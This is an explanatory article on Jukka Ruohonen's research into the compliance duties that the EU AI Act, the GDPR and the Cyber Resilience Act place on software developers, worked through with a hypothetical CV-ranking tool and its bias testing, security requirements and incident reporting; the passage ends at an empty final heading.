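# Jukka Ruohonen on AI Act compliance burdens for software developers and firms

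## Ruohonen's approach and the AI Act duties it concerns

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It imposes stricter duties on riskier uses, and most of the strict duties fall on whoever develops and markets an AI system. Jukka Ruohonen, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, studies what this law and the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws require of people who build software. He takes a legal provision, works out what a development team would have to do about it, and considers whether the result would be lawful. His work can show where compliance creates tasks for developers, but he does not measure the financial cost, so evidence on that has to come from other researchers.

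Ruohonen is an assistant professor in Sønderborg. According to his Internet Policy Review author profile, *Jukka Ruohonen*, his interests include software engineering, cyber security, technology policy and the European Union, and he has published nearly eighty peer-reviewed articles. He worked on data protection for years before the AI Act existed. In 2019 he, Kalle Hjerppe and Ville Leppänen published an analysis of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, as a source of software requirements. A paper on predicting the size of GDPR fines followed in 2020, and in 2022 he and Hjerppe published a study of the fines regulators had imposed. He also supervised Hjerppe's doctoral work on engineering techniques for data protection, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Data Protection Software Engineering Techniques*.

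Ruohonen deals directly with the AI Act in one paper, *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (24 December 2024), which examines whether developers may lawfully use sensitive personal data to correct bias in recruitment software. The paper is short and theoretical, and any account of his views on the Act rests mainly on it. The CSAuthors bibliography *Jukka Ruohonen*, which runs to November 2025, also lists a related 2025 position paper on specifying and verifying fairness requirements, but no title on the Act's rules for reporting serious incidents.

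His other recent legal work mostly concerns the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, December 2024) covers how firms and authorities handle reports of software flaws. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang, 2025) compares the CRA with data protection law, and *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski, 2025) is a broader treatment that includes reporting duties. This work matters to AI developers because a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too. Two other papers are less closely related: *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept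 of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (September 2025) and *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (February 2026).

### Risk classes and roles

Developers first have to establish whether their software is "AI" under the Act, since its duties apply only if it is. The legal test is whether a system infers how to generate its outputs. In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a compiler, which falls outside the Act however complex it is, and a program that has learned from data how to decide asylum cases, which falls inside. They find the boundary unclear for some logic-based systems, but expect that most programmers won't face this doubt because most of the systems in question learn from data.

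The European Commission has described the Act's structure as a "pyramid of criticality" with four tiers. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists these as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Article 5 prohibits the practices in the top tier. High-risk systems must meet a set of product requirements before they go on the market. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and minimal-risk systems carry essentially no duties.

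An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product already regulated by other EU laws, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. These include recruitment, promotion and dismissal, which is one reason Ruohonen chose recruitment for his scenarios. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

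Most product duties fall on the provider, which is the person or firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system in its work. A firm that writes a tool for ranking CVs is a provider, an employer that buys the tool is a deployer, and an employer that builds one for its own use is both. Hermanns and colleagues conclude that a programmer will usually be a provider or part of one. They add that a company can become a provider by modifying someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk. A small team that builds a hiring product on top of a general chatbot could easily overlook this.

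### What the provider of a high-risk system must produce

Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for the system itself. They mostly describe properties and leave developers to decide how to achieve them. The right-hand column below gives one possible output for each article, using an imaginary CV-ranking tool as the example.

| Article | What the provider must do | One engineering output |
|---|---|---|
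| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeat this throughout the system's life | A risk register that links each risk, such as the unfair rejection of older applicants, to a countermeasure and a test with a preset pass mark |
| 10, data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine the data for bias | A dataset report on where the CVs came from, which groups they cover and what is missing |
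| 11, technical documentation | Draw up a file with the elements listed in Annex IV before the system goes on the market, and keep it current | A versioned file on design, training and test results, updated with each release |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | A timestamped entry for every ranking, with the model version and a reference to the input |
| 13, instructions | Give deployers the information they need to interpret and use the output properly | A manual with the intended purpose, the measured accuracy and the kinds of CV that the tool ranks badly |
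| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | A recruiter's screen with controls to reverse a ranking and halt the tool |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it over the system's life | An automated test suite that includes CVs written to trick the model |

These outputs depend on one another. If the team retrains the model, the accuracy figure in the manual may be wrong, the test results in the technical file are out of date, and someone has to review the risk register again. Much of the work therefore recurs with each significant change, so counting the documents at launch would understate it.

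Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" are harder for an engineer to apply because the Act attaches no numbers to them. Hermanns and colleagues explain that legislators deliberately kept many requirements broad so that they would fit many cases and standardisation bodies could narrow them later. That narrowing has been slow. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that concrete mappings from the Act's requirements to practical checks "remain limited", and that this has contributed to uneven readiness across member states.

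### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Late standards are also the main reason the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026. They cited delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities, and wrote that keeping the old date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". They also conceded that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but gave no figure. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

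The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date for recruitment tools is sixteen months later than planned. Other parts of the Act already apply. The original prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, and a new one, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Transparency duties began in August 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026), but providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to make the output recognisable as artificial.

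A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the high-risk duties start may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change makes all the duties apply at once, so the exemption is less useful to a firm that often redesigns its software. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

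The amendment also moved a provision central to Ruohonen's paper, the permission to process sensitive data for bias correction. He cites it as Article 10(5), where it stood in 2024. The European Parliament and Council deleted that paragraph and placed its conditions in a new Article 4a. Providers can rely on the permission now, while they prepare for the December 2027 duties.

### Argumentative compliance

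Developers have few standards to follow, so they have to reason out whether a design is lawful. Ruohonen calls his way of doing this argumentative compliance. He presents it as a typical approach in software architecture and in requirements engineering, which turns needs, including legal ones, into statements that engineers can build and test. The general approach draws on argumentation theory and formal logic, but Ruohonen uses only two patterns of reasoning, which he takes from work by Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan (2011) on how organisations justify their compliance.

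The first pattern concerns necessary conditions. In its usual form, someone names a goal and a measure and asks whether the goal would have failed without the measure. The second concerns compensating measures: could a different measure have taken the place of the one chosen? Ruohonen alters the first pattern. He sets goals aside and asks whether one can reasonably deduce that a measure is legally invalid. If it is, non-compliance follows, and compliance means that all the measures are valid. Writing V(m) for "measure m is legally valid", a project with measures m₁ to mₙ complies when

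V(m₁) ∧ V(m₂) ∧ … ∧ V(mₙ)

is true. A single invalid measure makes the whole expression false. His two kinds of verdict therefore differ in strength. To find non-compliance he needs one flaw. To find compliance he would have to check everything, which a short scenario cannot do, so he concludes only that compliance "can be reasonably assumed" provided that the GDPR's other requirements are met.

The AI Act itself also imposes a necessity test, allowing the use of sensitive data only where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Suppose that an engineer proposes to collect applicants' ethnic origin in order to test a CV-ranking tool. The engineer first asks whether the measure is legally valid, which requires an exception in the GDPR, since that law generally forbids processing such data. The engineer then asks whether the test needs this information at all, and finally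 whether synthetic or anonymised data would do instead. Here Ruohonen's second pattern coincides with the law, because the Act permits the use of sensitive data only if there is no workable alternative. The team must use an alternative if one exists, and record why if none does. On Ruohonen's reading, the GDPR no longer applies once the team switches to synthetic or anonymised data, since neither is personal data.

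A checklist works in the opposite direction, from the duty to the evidence, so it can miss problems with the measure itself. In a hypothetical case that Ruohonen does not discuss, a team stores every applicant's full CV in the system's log, and an auditor ticks the box for Article 12. Someone who started from the measure would ask whether the GDPR permits so much storage, and whether a reference number and a model version would serve the same purpose. But Ruohonen's definition, read literally, is true of a team that has taken no measures at all, since it has taken no invalid ones. An engineer who starts from measures therefore still needs a list of duties to notice what is missing.

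Ruohonen identifies the tasks involved in the ethnic-origin test, which are considering the alternatives and writing down why they failed, but does not estimate their cost. An economist who wanted to price the test would need the hours spent trying synthetic data, the wages of the people who tried it, the lawyer's fee and the number of times the team repeats the exercise. Ruohonen's reasoning includes no quantities and gives no reason to think that one lawful design would be cheaper than another.

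The method also cannot show how often real firms fail to comply. The developers in Ruohonen's paper are hypothetical, and he assumes that they are professional, ethical and already aware of the bias in their system. Surveys and experiments would be needed to find out whether ordinary developers could carry out the reasoning. His conclusions are also one researcher's reading of the law, and a regulator or a court might disagree. Even a team that meets every legal condition for using sensitive data to correct bias could end up with a tool that discriminates as much as before, and only measuring the tool's output would reveal this.

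## Correcting bias in a recruitment system under the AI Act and the GDPR

A provider of recruitment software must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To find an ethnic bias, it needs to know the ethnic origin of the people in the data, but the GDPR generally forbids processing that information. Ruohonen built his 2024 paper around this dilemma. The developers in his scenarios want to correct a known bias by collecting more data about prospective employees. By "bias" he means a sample that does not represent the population, a narrow definition that suits that remedy.

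Removing ethnicity from the system does not solve the problem. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Marvin van Bekkum (2025) adapts an example from a Dutch audit. A public agency uses software to look for fraud among students who receive grants, and the software considers their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. Each of these factors could stand in for ethnic origin, and so could a combination of factors that look harmless individually. The agency can find out whether they do only by comparing the factors with the students' actual ethnic origin.

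The GDPR requires a lawful basis for using any personal data. For special categories, such as ethnic origin, it also requires that one of ten exceptions to the general ban apply. The AI Act allows the use of such data under the exception for substantial public interest, but adds its own conditions.

### The six conditions

As enacted in 2024, Article 10(5) limited this route to providers of high-risk systems, who had to meet all six conditions below. The right-hand column shows one way a recruitment team could meet them.

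| Condition in Article 10(5) | Engineering task |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively | Try the bias test on synthetic, anonymised and public data first, and keep the results |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes, store the key elsewhere and block exports from the test environment |
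| (c) Strict and documented access controls, with confidentiality duties for authorised staff | Set up named accounts, an access log and signed confidentiality terms |
| (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to it | Keep the data where no client, contractor or research partner can open it |
| (e) Deletion after the correction or at the end of the retention period, whichever is earlier | Set an expiry date at collection and write a deletion routine that covers copies and backups |
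| (f) Processing records that explain why sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data were not enough | Write the explanation before collection starts and attach the results from (a) |

Van Bekkum interprets the Act's strict necessity test through the case law of the EU Court of Justice, under which a measure must have a precisely defined purpose and be the least intrusive one that works. A team would therefore have to state which bias it is looking for and what method it will use, and use only a sample of the records if a sample is enough. The Act defines neither "bias" nor the result that counts as a correction, so the team also has to choose a measurable threshold and be ready to defend it.

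### Ruohonen's eight scenarios

Ruohonen considers consent the easiest case. He concludes that a company probably breaks the law if it relies on people's consent to use their sensitive data, because data protection regulators do not accept consent as freely given when an employer has so much more power than the person it asks.

Ruohonen is more favourable to a team that corrects a bias by age or gender. Neither is a special category under the GDPR, so the six conditions do not apply. Both appear in EU anti-discrimination law, and he therefore thinks a legal obligation may serve as the lawful basis. For ethnic origin, which is a special category, he relies on the AI Act's statement that bias correction is a matter of substantial public interest. He considers it reasonable to assume compliance if the developers meet all six conditions and the GDPR's other requirements. He calls this public-interest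 scenario the most important of the eight, but notes that regulators and courts have not yet interpreted it.

A company that collects ethnic data to correct a bias and later uses it for marketing breaks both laws. The AI Act permits using the data only for bias work, the GDPR forbids reusing it for an incompatible purpose, and the company has probably also missed the deletion deadline. Ruohonen likewise finds that a European team fails to comply if it shares the data with overseas specialists in unbiased AI. The GDPR's rules would allow such sharing, but condition (d) of the AI Act prohibits it. Van Bekkum notes that a provider can apparently still receive anonymised data from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

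Next, Ruohonen imagines developers who gather CVs from personal websites and infer gender, age and ethnicity from the photographs. He suggests that non-compliance "might be present" despite the GDPR's exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public. His reason is that European regulators have repeatedly fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI, often for breaching the GDPR's principles of lawfulness and transparency.

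Article 5 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a further reason for doubt that he does not raise. It bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, but a provider that ran such a system on scraped portraits would struggle to claim the exemption, since the dispute is about whether it acquired them lawfully.

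In the scenario on synthetic and anonymised data, a provider builds a hiring system for a government agency using sensitive data, and academics later publish a paper showing that census data would have been enough. This means the provider collected the sensitive data unnecessarily, and so unlawfully. Van Bekkum's grant example suggests a defence, because public statistics on ethnicity by postcode describe the general population, which may differ from the students who received grants. Job applicants could differ from the general population too. Van Bekkum is more cautious than Ruohonen about whether synthetic data falls outside the GDPR, which he thinks depends on whether anyone can link it to an individual. He adds that a team needs a real sample to generate representative synthetic records, so it may need the exception anyway.

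Ruohonen gives no clear verdict on proxy variables, as when developers have collected no sensitive data but a home address reveals ethnic origin because minorities live in particular suburbs. The developers could collect every characteristic that national law protects, correlate each one with every variable in the system, drop or adjust the variables that correlate, and delete the sensitive data. He thinks this would certainly conflict with the GDPR's ideal of collecting as little data as possible. The protected characteristics also vary by country; Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France, for example, include union membership. And a team that checked one variable at a time would miss the combinations that van Bekkum warns about.

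Ruohonen suggests anonymised recruitment as an alternative, in which applicants leave out details known to cause discrimination. He cites evidence that this reduces discrimination, particularly in the early stages of selection. It also avoids collecting sensitive data. But an applicant who omits a name and address may still list a school or a language that reveals the same information. Without ethnic data, the team also cannot measure whether bias remains.

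Using a proven proxy for a protected characteristic may still be lawful if it is justified. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain that a neutral rule which disadvantages a protected group usually counts as indirect discrimination, though an organisation may justify it by a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Their example is a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police applicants, which excludes most women. A correlation can alert developers to such a rule, but they still need a legal judgement on whether it is justified.

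### A worked example: 1,875 missing records

Ruohonen gives no figures, so the following case is invented to show the scale of the task. A provider has 10,000 past applications. Only 500 of them, or 5%, come from an ethnic minority that makes up 20% of the population. If the provider adds *x* minority records, the share reaches 20% when

(500 + *x*) / (10,000 + *x*) = 0.20

which gives *x* = 1,875. The enlarged dataset has 11,875 records, including 2,375 from the minority.

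The provider first has to show that it needs these records. It could instead give each existing minority record a weight of 4.75 in training, which produces the same 20% share without collecting anyone else's data. More records would, however, allow more precise estimates. Suppose the tool shortlists one in ten minority applicants. With 500 records, the team can estimate that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, and with 2,375 records to within about 1.2. If the suspected bias is ten percentage points, 500 records are enough to detect it, and the extra 1,875 are hard to call strictly necessary for detection. Van Bekkum mentions power analysis, a statistical method for finding the smallest adequate sample, which a team could use before collecting any data.

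The team does not know in advance which applicants belong to the minority. If 5% of new applicants do, it has to ask 37,500 people about their ethnic origin to find 1,875, and the other 35,625 answers are sensitive data too. A survey of the general population would need only 9,375 people to find the same number, but most of them would never have applied for the job, so the team would have no hiring decisions to learn from. The team also has to choose between letting people describe their own ethnicity and giving them fixed categories, and van Bekkum knows of no established best practice for this choice. Buying the records would also be difficult. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the original proposal gave data brokers no route to collect such data for providers or sell it to them.

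The team replaces names with codes, keeps ethnic origin in a separate table and lets two named analysts open it. They link the table to the applications only to compare shortlisting rates and retrain the model. Retraining may not make the tool fairer, though. If past recruiters marked minority applicants down, 1,875 more decisions by the same recruiters will add more of that bias, even if the sample now looks representative.

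When the retrained model meets the threshold, the team deletes the ethnicity table and its backups. It also has to search the CVs, since some will mention a religion, an illness or a trade union.

### Retraining and security knowledge

Ruohonen infers from the deletion condition that developers may use sensitive data only during training. He sees this limit as a problem because, according to research he cites, developers continuously retrain many AI models after launch.

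In the example, suppose that another 10,000 applications arrive the following year and 5% again come from the minority. If the provider kept the 1,875 added records, the minority share is now about 13%, and the provider needs another 1,875 to get back to 20%. If it deleted them all, it has 1,000 minority records among 20,000 and needs to add 3,750. It also no longer knows which records belong to the minority, because it has deleted the ethnicity table.

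Van Bekkum thinks legislators deliberately permitted bias detection and correction but left out monitoring, so that providers would not process sensitive data throughout a system's life. A provider could ease the problem by generating synthetic records before it deletes the real ones, if nobody could trace them to individuals. These records would become outdated as the applicants changed, however. The provider might also treat each retraining as a new correction with its own justification. The Act's wording does not settle whether it could do this indefinitely, and a regulator might well regard repeated corrections as monitoring.

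Ruohonen also stresses a lack of security and privacy knowledge among professional software engineers, which he expects will make it hard for them to meet the security conditions of both the AI Act and the GDPR. The inference is plausible, but he gives no figures, and the studies he cites concern software development in general, not teams that build hiring tools. In the example, a small mistake would be enough to cause a breach. An engineer might store the key to the codes in the same database as the ethnicity table, or delete the table but leave a copy in last night's backup.

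### Did the AI Act solve the GDPR problem?

Ruohonen writes that the AI Act has "largely addressed" a concern about the GDPR, and cites van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius as its source. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), they argued that the GDPR prohibits using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination in many circumstances. They set out the arguments for and against a new exception without calling for one. In slides from 2023, van Bekkum lists data breaches, a chilling effect and unforeseen later uses among the arguments against. Ruohonen represents them fairly when he writes that the GDPR "might need" an exemption.

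He is right on the main point, and the two scholars agree with him. In the IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, they describe the provision as an exception to the GDPR's ban. But van Bekkum later found considerable gaps in it. Only providers could use the exception, so an employer that bought a hiring tool could not test the tool on its own applicants' ethnic data. A provider in Greece might know little about how an employer in the Netherlands used its tool, and Article 10 did not require the two to cooperate. The exception also covered only biases in the datasets used for development, not those that come from the algorithm's design or how people use it.

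The exception did not cover systems outside the high-risk class. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch dating app whose developer had to correct a biased algorithm but could not use the exception, because dating apps are not high-risk. Ruohonen's "largely" is therefore accurate for the case he examined, in which a provider corrects its data before launch, but too strong for most others.

Providers also lacked guidance on which biases to look for. The European Commission has requested a standard covering bias and proxy discrimination, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft on bias management had not yet reached public enquiry in early 2026.

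There is little sign that other researchers have tested Ruohonen's readings. The literature review in Meding's *It's complicated* (2025) cites Ruohonen's paper as one of two examples of short studies on fairness and the AI Act, but does not discuss its scenarios.

### What Article 4a changed

The European Parliament and Council closed several of these gaps in the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 4a leaves the six conditions almost unchanged for providers of high-risk systems. Its second paragraph extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer may now use this permission to test a hiring tool it bought, and the dating app's developer could use it too.

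The second paragraph is also not limited to development datasets. An employer may therefore be freer to test a tool in use than the provider that built it, but the deletion condition still makes permanent monitoring doubtful.

Finding a lawful basis under the GDPR has become harder. Van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias. The new paragraph states that it creates no such obligation, so an employer would need another basis, perhaps its legitimate interests. People can object to processing on that basis, and if many do, the data may no longer be representative. Providers of recruitment tools face a similar problem until December 2027, when their duty to examine data begins. Parliament and Council call Article 4a a "legal basis", but they connect it to the GDPR's exception for sensitive data, which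 is a separate requirement.

The wider permission has critics. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, concludes that the amending law weakens or complicates safeguards for special categories of data. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test for everyone. But it drops the restriction to providers, which van Bekkum had counted as a protection in itself because it limited how many organisations could hold the data.

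Most of Ruohonen's conclusions still hold. The public-interest scenario is now better supported, because Parliament and Council state that bias detection and correction are a substantial public interest. Applicants' consent is as doubtful as before. Reusing the data for marketing remains unlawful, as does sharing it, though an employer can now run the test itself and send the provider only anonymous totals. Developers who suspect a proxy can now look for it in more kinds of system, but they still have to justify every characteristic they collect. The unchanged deletion condition poses the same problem as in 2024 for a provider that retrains its model every month.

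## How duties from several EU laws meet in one software product

A provider that corrects a bias in its recruitment tool has to satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR. If employers install the tool on their own machines and it connects to a network, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also applies. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the CRA covers almost all networked hardware and software but excludes cloud computing. A tool sold purely as an online service would therefore generally fall outside it. Ruohonen has examined such overlaps in several papers, but only among data protection and cybersecurity laws, so those papers apply to a high-risk AI system only by inference.

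### What the CRA adds to the GDPR

In *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang consider a product that processes personal data and already complies with the GDPR, and ask what its developers would still have to do to comply with the CRA. If G is the set of GDPR requirements and C the set of CRA requirements, the overlap is C ∩ G, and the new work is C \ G, the CRA requirements with no counterpart in the GDPR.

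For the CRA, they used only the essential requirements in Annex I, which broadly describe the properties a product must have before it is sold. For the GDPR, they relied on earlier research. They used no formal extraction method because they thought the CRA's requirements were easy to identify, though not always easy to interpret. They matched the two laws by reading them, and sorted the CRA's requirements into general qualities (such as confidentiality), functions the software must perform, and tasks for the organisation.

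They found five overlaps, though the two laws seldom require exactly the same thing:

- **Confidentiality, integrity and availability.** Both laws require all three and mention encryption. The CRA also protects commands, programs and configuration from tampering.
- **Data minimisation.** Both limit collection to what a purpose requires, but the CRA applies this to non-personal data too.
- **Traceability.** Both call for records of what happens to data. Under the CRA these should in principle cover every creation, reading, change and deletion.
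- **Erasure.** The GDPR gives individuals a right to deletion in many cases. The CRA requires a secure and easy way to remove all data and settings from the product.
- **Security testing.** Both require it regularly. The GDPR includes organisational measures, and the CRA adds reviews.

The remaining requirements fall into seven groups. The right-hand column gives an example of the work each would cause for the hiring tool.

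| New CRA requirement | Work for the team |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Check every component against public vulnerability databases before release |
| Secure defaults | Ship the tool with access controls on and unneeded features off |
| Security updates, typically for at least five years | Maintain supported versions, issue free patches and, where suitable, build automatic updates that users can postpone or turn off |
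| Small attack surface | List the external interfaces and close those the tool does not need |
| Exploitation mitigation | Choose and enable techniques that limit the damage an attacker can do through a flaw |
| Software bill of materials | Generate a list of components and their dependencies, and give it to the authorities on request |
| Vulnerability coordination | Publish a disclosure policy and a contact address, fix flaws without delay and issue advisories |

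The count of seven depends partly on how the paper groups the requirements. For instance, it describes a duty to limit harm to other devices and networks as new, but discusses it under the overlap on availability. It also notes a slight contradiction in the list, since an automatic update function gives attackers another target.

The paper concludes that the requirements do not seem "overly burdensome" to design and implement, except perhaps in sectors with specialised products. This conclusion does not cover maintenance. A team that releases a version every month would repeat the component check sixty times in five years. The paper also cites an industry survey in which firms rarely conducted security audits and only occasionally analysed attack surfaces, so those firms would have more to build than the conclusion suggests.

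Ruohonen and Timmers are similarly relaxed about the CRA's rules on handling vulnerabilities, because responsible vendors have long done most of what the rules require. But they also cite research by Risto, Sethi and Katara on makers of industrial equipment, and report that some vendors struggled with the obligations because they lacked expertise. The burden therefore depends heavily on what a firm already does.

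The mapping paper appeared in the workshop proceedings of a 2025 IEEE requirements engineering conference. Ruohonen relied on it in his later work on risk and vulnerability reporting, but that is not an independent test of the matching.

### Five laws and their notions of risk

Both the CRA and the GDPR base the level of protection a product needs on a risk analysis. A team that hopes to do one analysis for both laws has to know whether they use "risk" in the same sense. Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski examine this question in *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation*.

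The paper compares five laws: the GDPR, the CRA, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which provides for product certification, and two directives on critical sectors. Of these directives, NIS2 deals with cybersecurity, while the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive also covers natural disasters. The paper mentions the AI Act only in passing and deliberately leaves out the CRA articles that refer to that act.

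Ruohonen and colleagues classify each of five EU laws on six dimensions, including whether it focuses on attackers, technical systems or whatever needs protection, and whether it concerns development, operation or both. All five laws define risk conventionally, as the likelihood of an event combined with its impact. None explicitly recognises that some risk may remain after countermeasures. The laws differ mainly in what they protect. The GDPR protects individuals, the CRA and the Cybersecurity Act protect products and their users, and the other two, both directives, protect critical infrastructure.

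Suppose a flaw in the hiring tool exposes the health details of forty applicants without interrupting the service. An engineer who scored only the disruption would rate the impact low, but the GDPR requires attention to the applicants' rights. A shared risk register would therefore need separate impact scores for disruption and for effects on people's rights. It would also need a field for residual risk, because Article 9 of the AI Act, unlike the five laws, explicitly requires the provider to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

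Ruohonen and his co-authors write that "complexity and compliance burden have increased", but they infer this from the breadth of the laws and do not measure it. Their conclusion is compatible with the milder verdict on the CRA, since a firm might manage seven technical requirements and still find five laws hard to administer. They advise firms to look for synergies, using one risk analysis for the overlapping requirements of the CRA, CER and NIS2, and to deal with the rest case by case. This is harder for a firm that sells a standard product, because it must consider foreseeable uses but may not know its customers.

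In *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies*, Ruohonen (2024) had already warned of duplicated work. The paper covers NIS2, CER and two laws that were then proposals, the CRA and the Cyber Solidarity Act, but not the AI Act. He suggested that firms in critical sectors might have to repeat risk assessments if authorities failed to coordinate NIS2 with CER. He also observed that a single data breach may involve the data protection, cybersecurity and law enforcement authorities. He stressed that these were possible problems and that only later evaluation could show whether they had occurred.

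### Shared, separate and conflicting tasks

The simplest example of overlap is encrypting stored applications, which helps the provider meet the security requirements of both the GDPR and the CRA. A single logging component could serve three laws if the team specifies that it must record each ranking for Article 12 of the AI Act and each access to an application for the CRA and the GDPR.

Other tasks remain separate even when they have the same name. When an applicant wants her data erased, the employer needs to find and delete one person's records, but retiring a computer requires a function that wipes the whole installation, so the team has to build both. Similarly, a software bill of materials lists the tool's components but doesn't help with the examination of training data for bias that the AI Act requires.

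The clearest conflict between duties concerns logs. The mapping paper recommends balancing traceability against data minimisation. A complete record of who opened which CV helps the team investigate an intrusion, but also gives an intruder more personal data to steal. The team can reduce the conflict by logging reference numbers, restricting access and setting an expiry date. The dispute over collecting ethnic data for bias tests involves a similar trade-off, because the data helps the team detect bias but adds to the personal data it holds.

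Patches could create another conflict that Ruohonen does not discuss. Suppose applicants can raise their ranking by hiding text in a CV. The CRA requires a prompt fix, but if the fix involves retraining the model, the provider must also repeat its accuracy and bias tests for the AI Act. The CRA requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible. This keeps some patches small, but a retrained model may still rank applicants differently.

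### One leak and three reporting duties

Suppose attackers use a flaw in the installed hiring tool to copy applicants' data from several employers. The provider and the employers learn of the attack at 10:00 on a Tuesday. The table shows who must report what. A CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | CRA, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 73 |
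|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system |
| Who reports | Each employer, as the controller of its applicants' data | The provider, as manufacturer | The provider |
| Recipient | The data protection authority, and the applicants if the risk is high | The national CSIRT and ENISA, and the affected users | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
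| Deadline | 72 hours for the authority: Friday, 10:00 | Early warning in 24 hours: Wednesday, 10:00. Fuller notification in 72 hours: Friday, 10:00. A final report follows | At most 15 days, and less for certain severe incidents |
| In force now? | Yes, since 2018 | Yes, since 11 September 2026 | Probably not for recruitment tools before 2 December 2027 |

Under the CRA, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

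The employers hold the data, so they notify the data protection authorities, while the provider reports the flaw. A provider that keeps copies for its own purposes, such as testing for bias, would also have a GDPR duty. An employer may learn of the leak only when the provider warns its users, and the employer's 72 hours would then start later. If the employer is a hospital or another organisation under NIS2, it may have to send another set of reports, also due within 24 hours, 72 hours and about a month.

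The reporting triggers differ too. If a security researcher finds the flaw and nobody has exploited it, the provider does not have to report it under the CRA, and there may be no data breach. If attackers have exploited it, the provider must report it under the CRA even when no personal data leaked.

Article 73 is the hardest of the three to apply. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, if an incident or malfunction of the AI system directly or indirectly leads to it. A leak of applicants' data could qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right, but an ordinary storage flaw may not count as an incident of the AI system. For Annex III systems, Article 73 narrows the reporting duty where another EU law already requires equivalent reports. Breaches of fundamental rights must still be reported, however, so this exception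 would not help the provider here.

The duties also start on different dates. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a 2026 paper on audit records for AI agents, notes that the CRA's reporting article has applied since 11 September 2026, but the rest of the law applies only from 11 December 2027. A provider must therefore already report an exploited flaw within 24 hours, but does not yet need the bill of materials that would help locate it. The full CRA takes effect nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools.

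The provider could collect the facts once and use them in several reports. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), providers use the European Commission's form for AI incidents to report the start, end and detection dates, the software version and the likely cause, and they give the definitive cause in the final report. The CRA's staged reports use much of the same information. The employers would still have to add the number of applicants affected and the likely consequences for them.

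### Ruohonen's view of incident reporting

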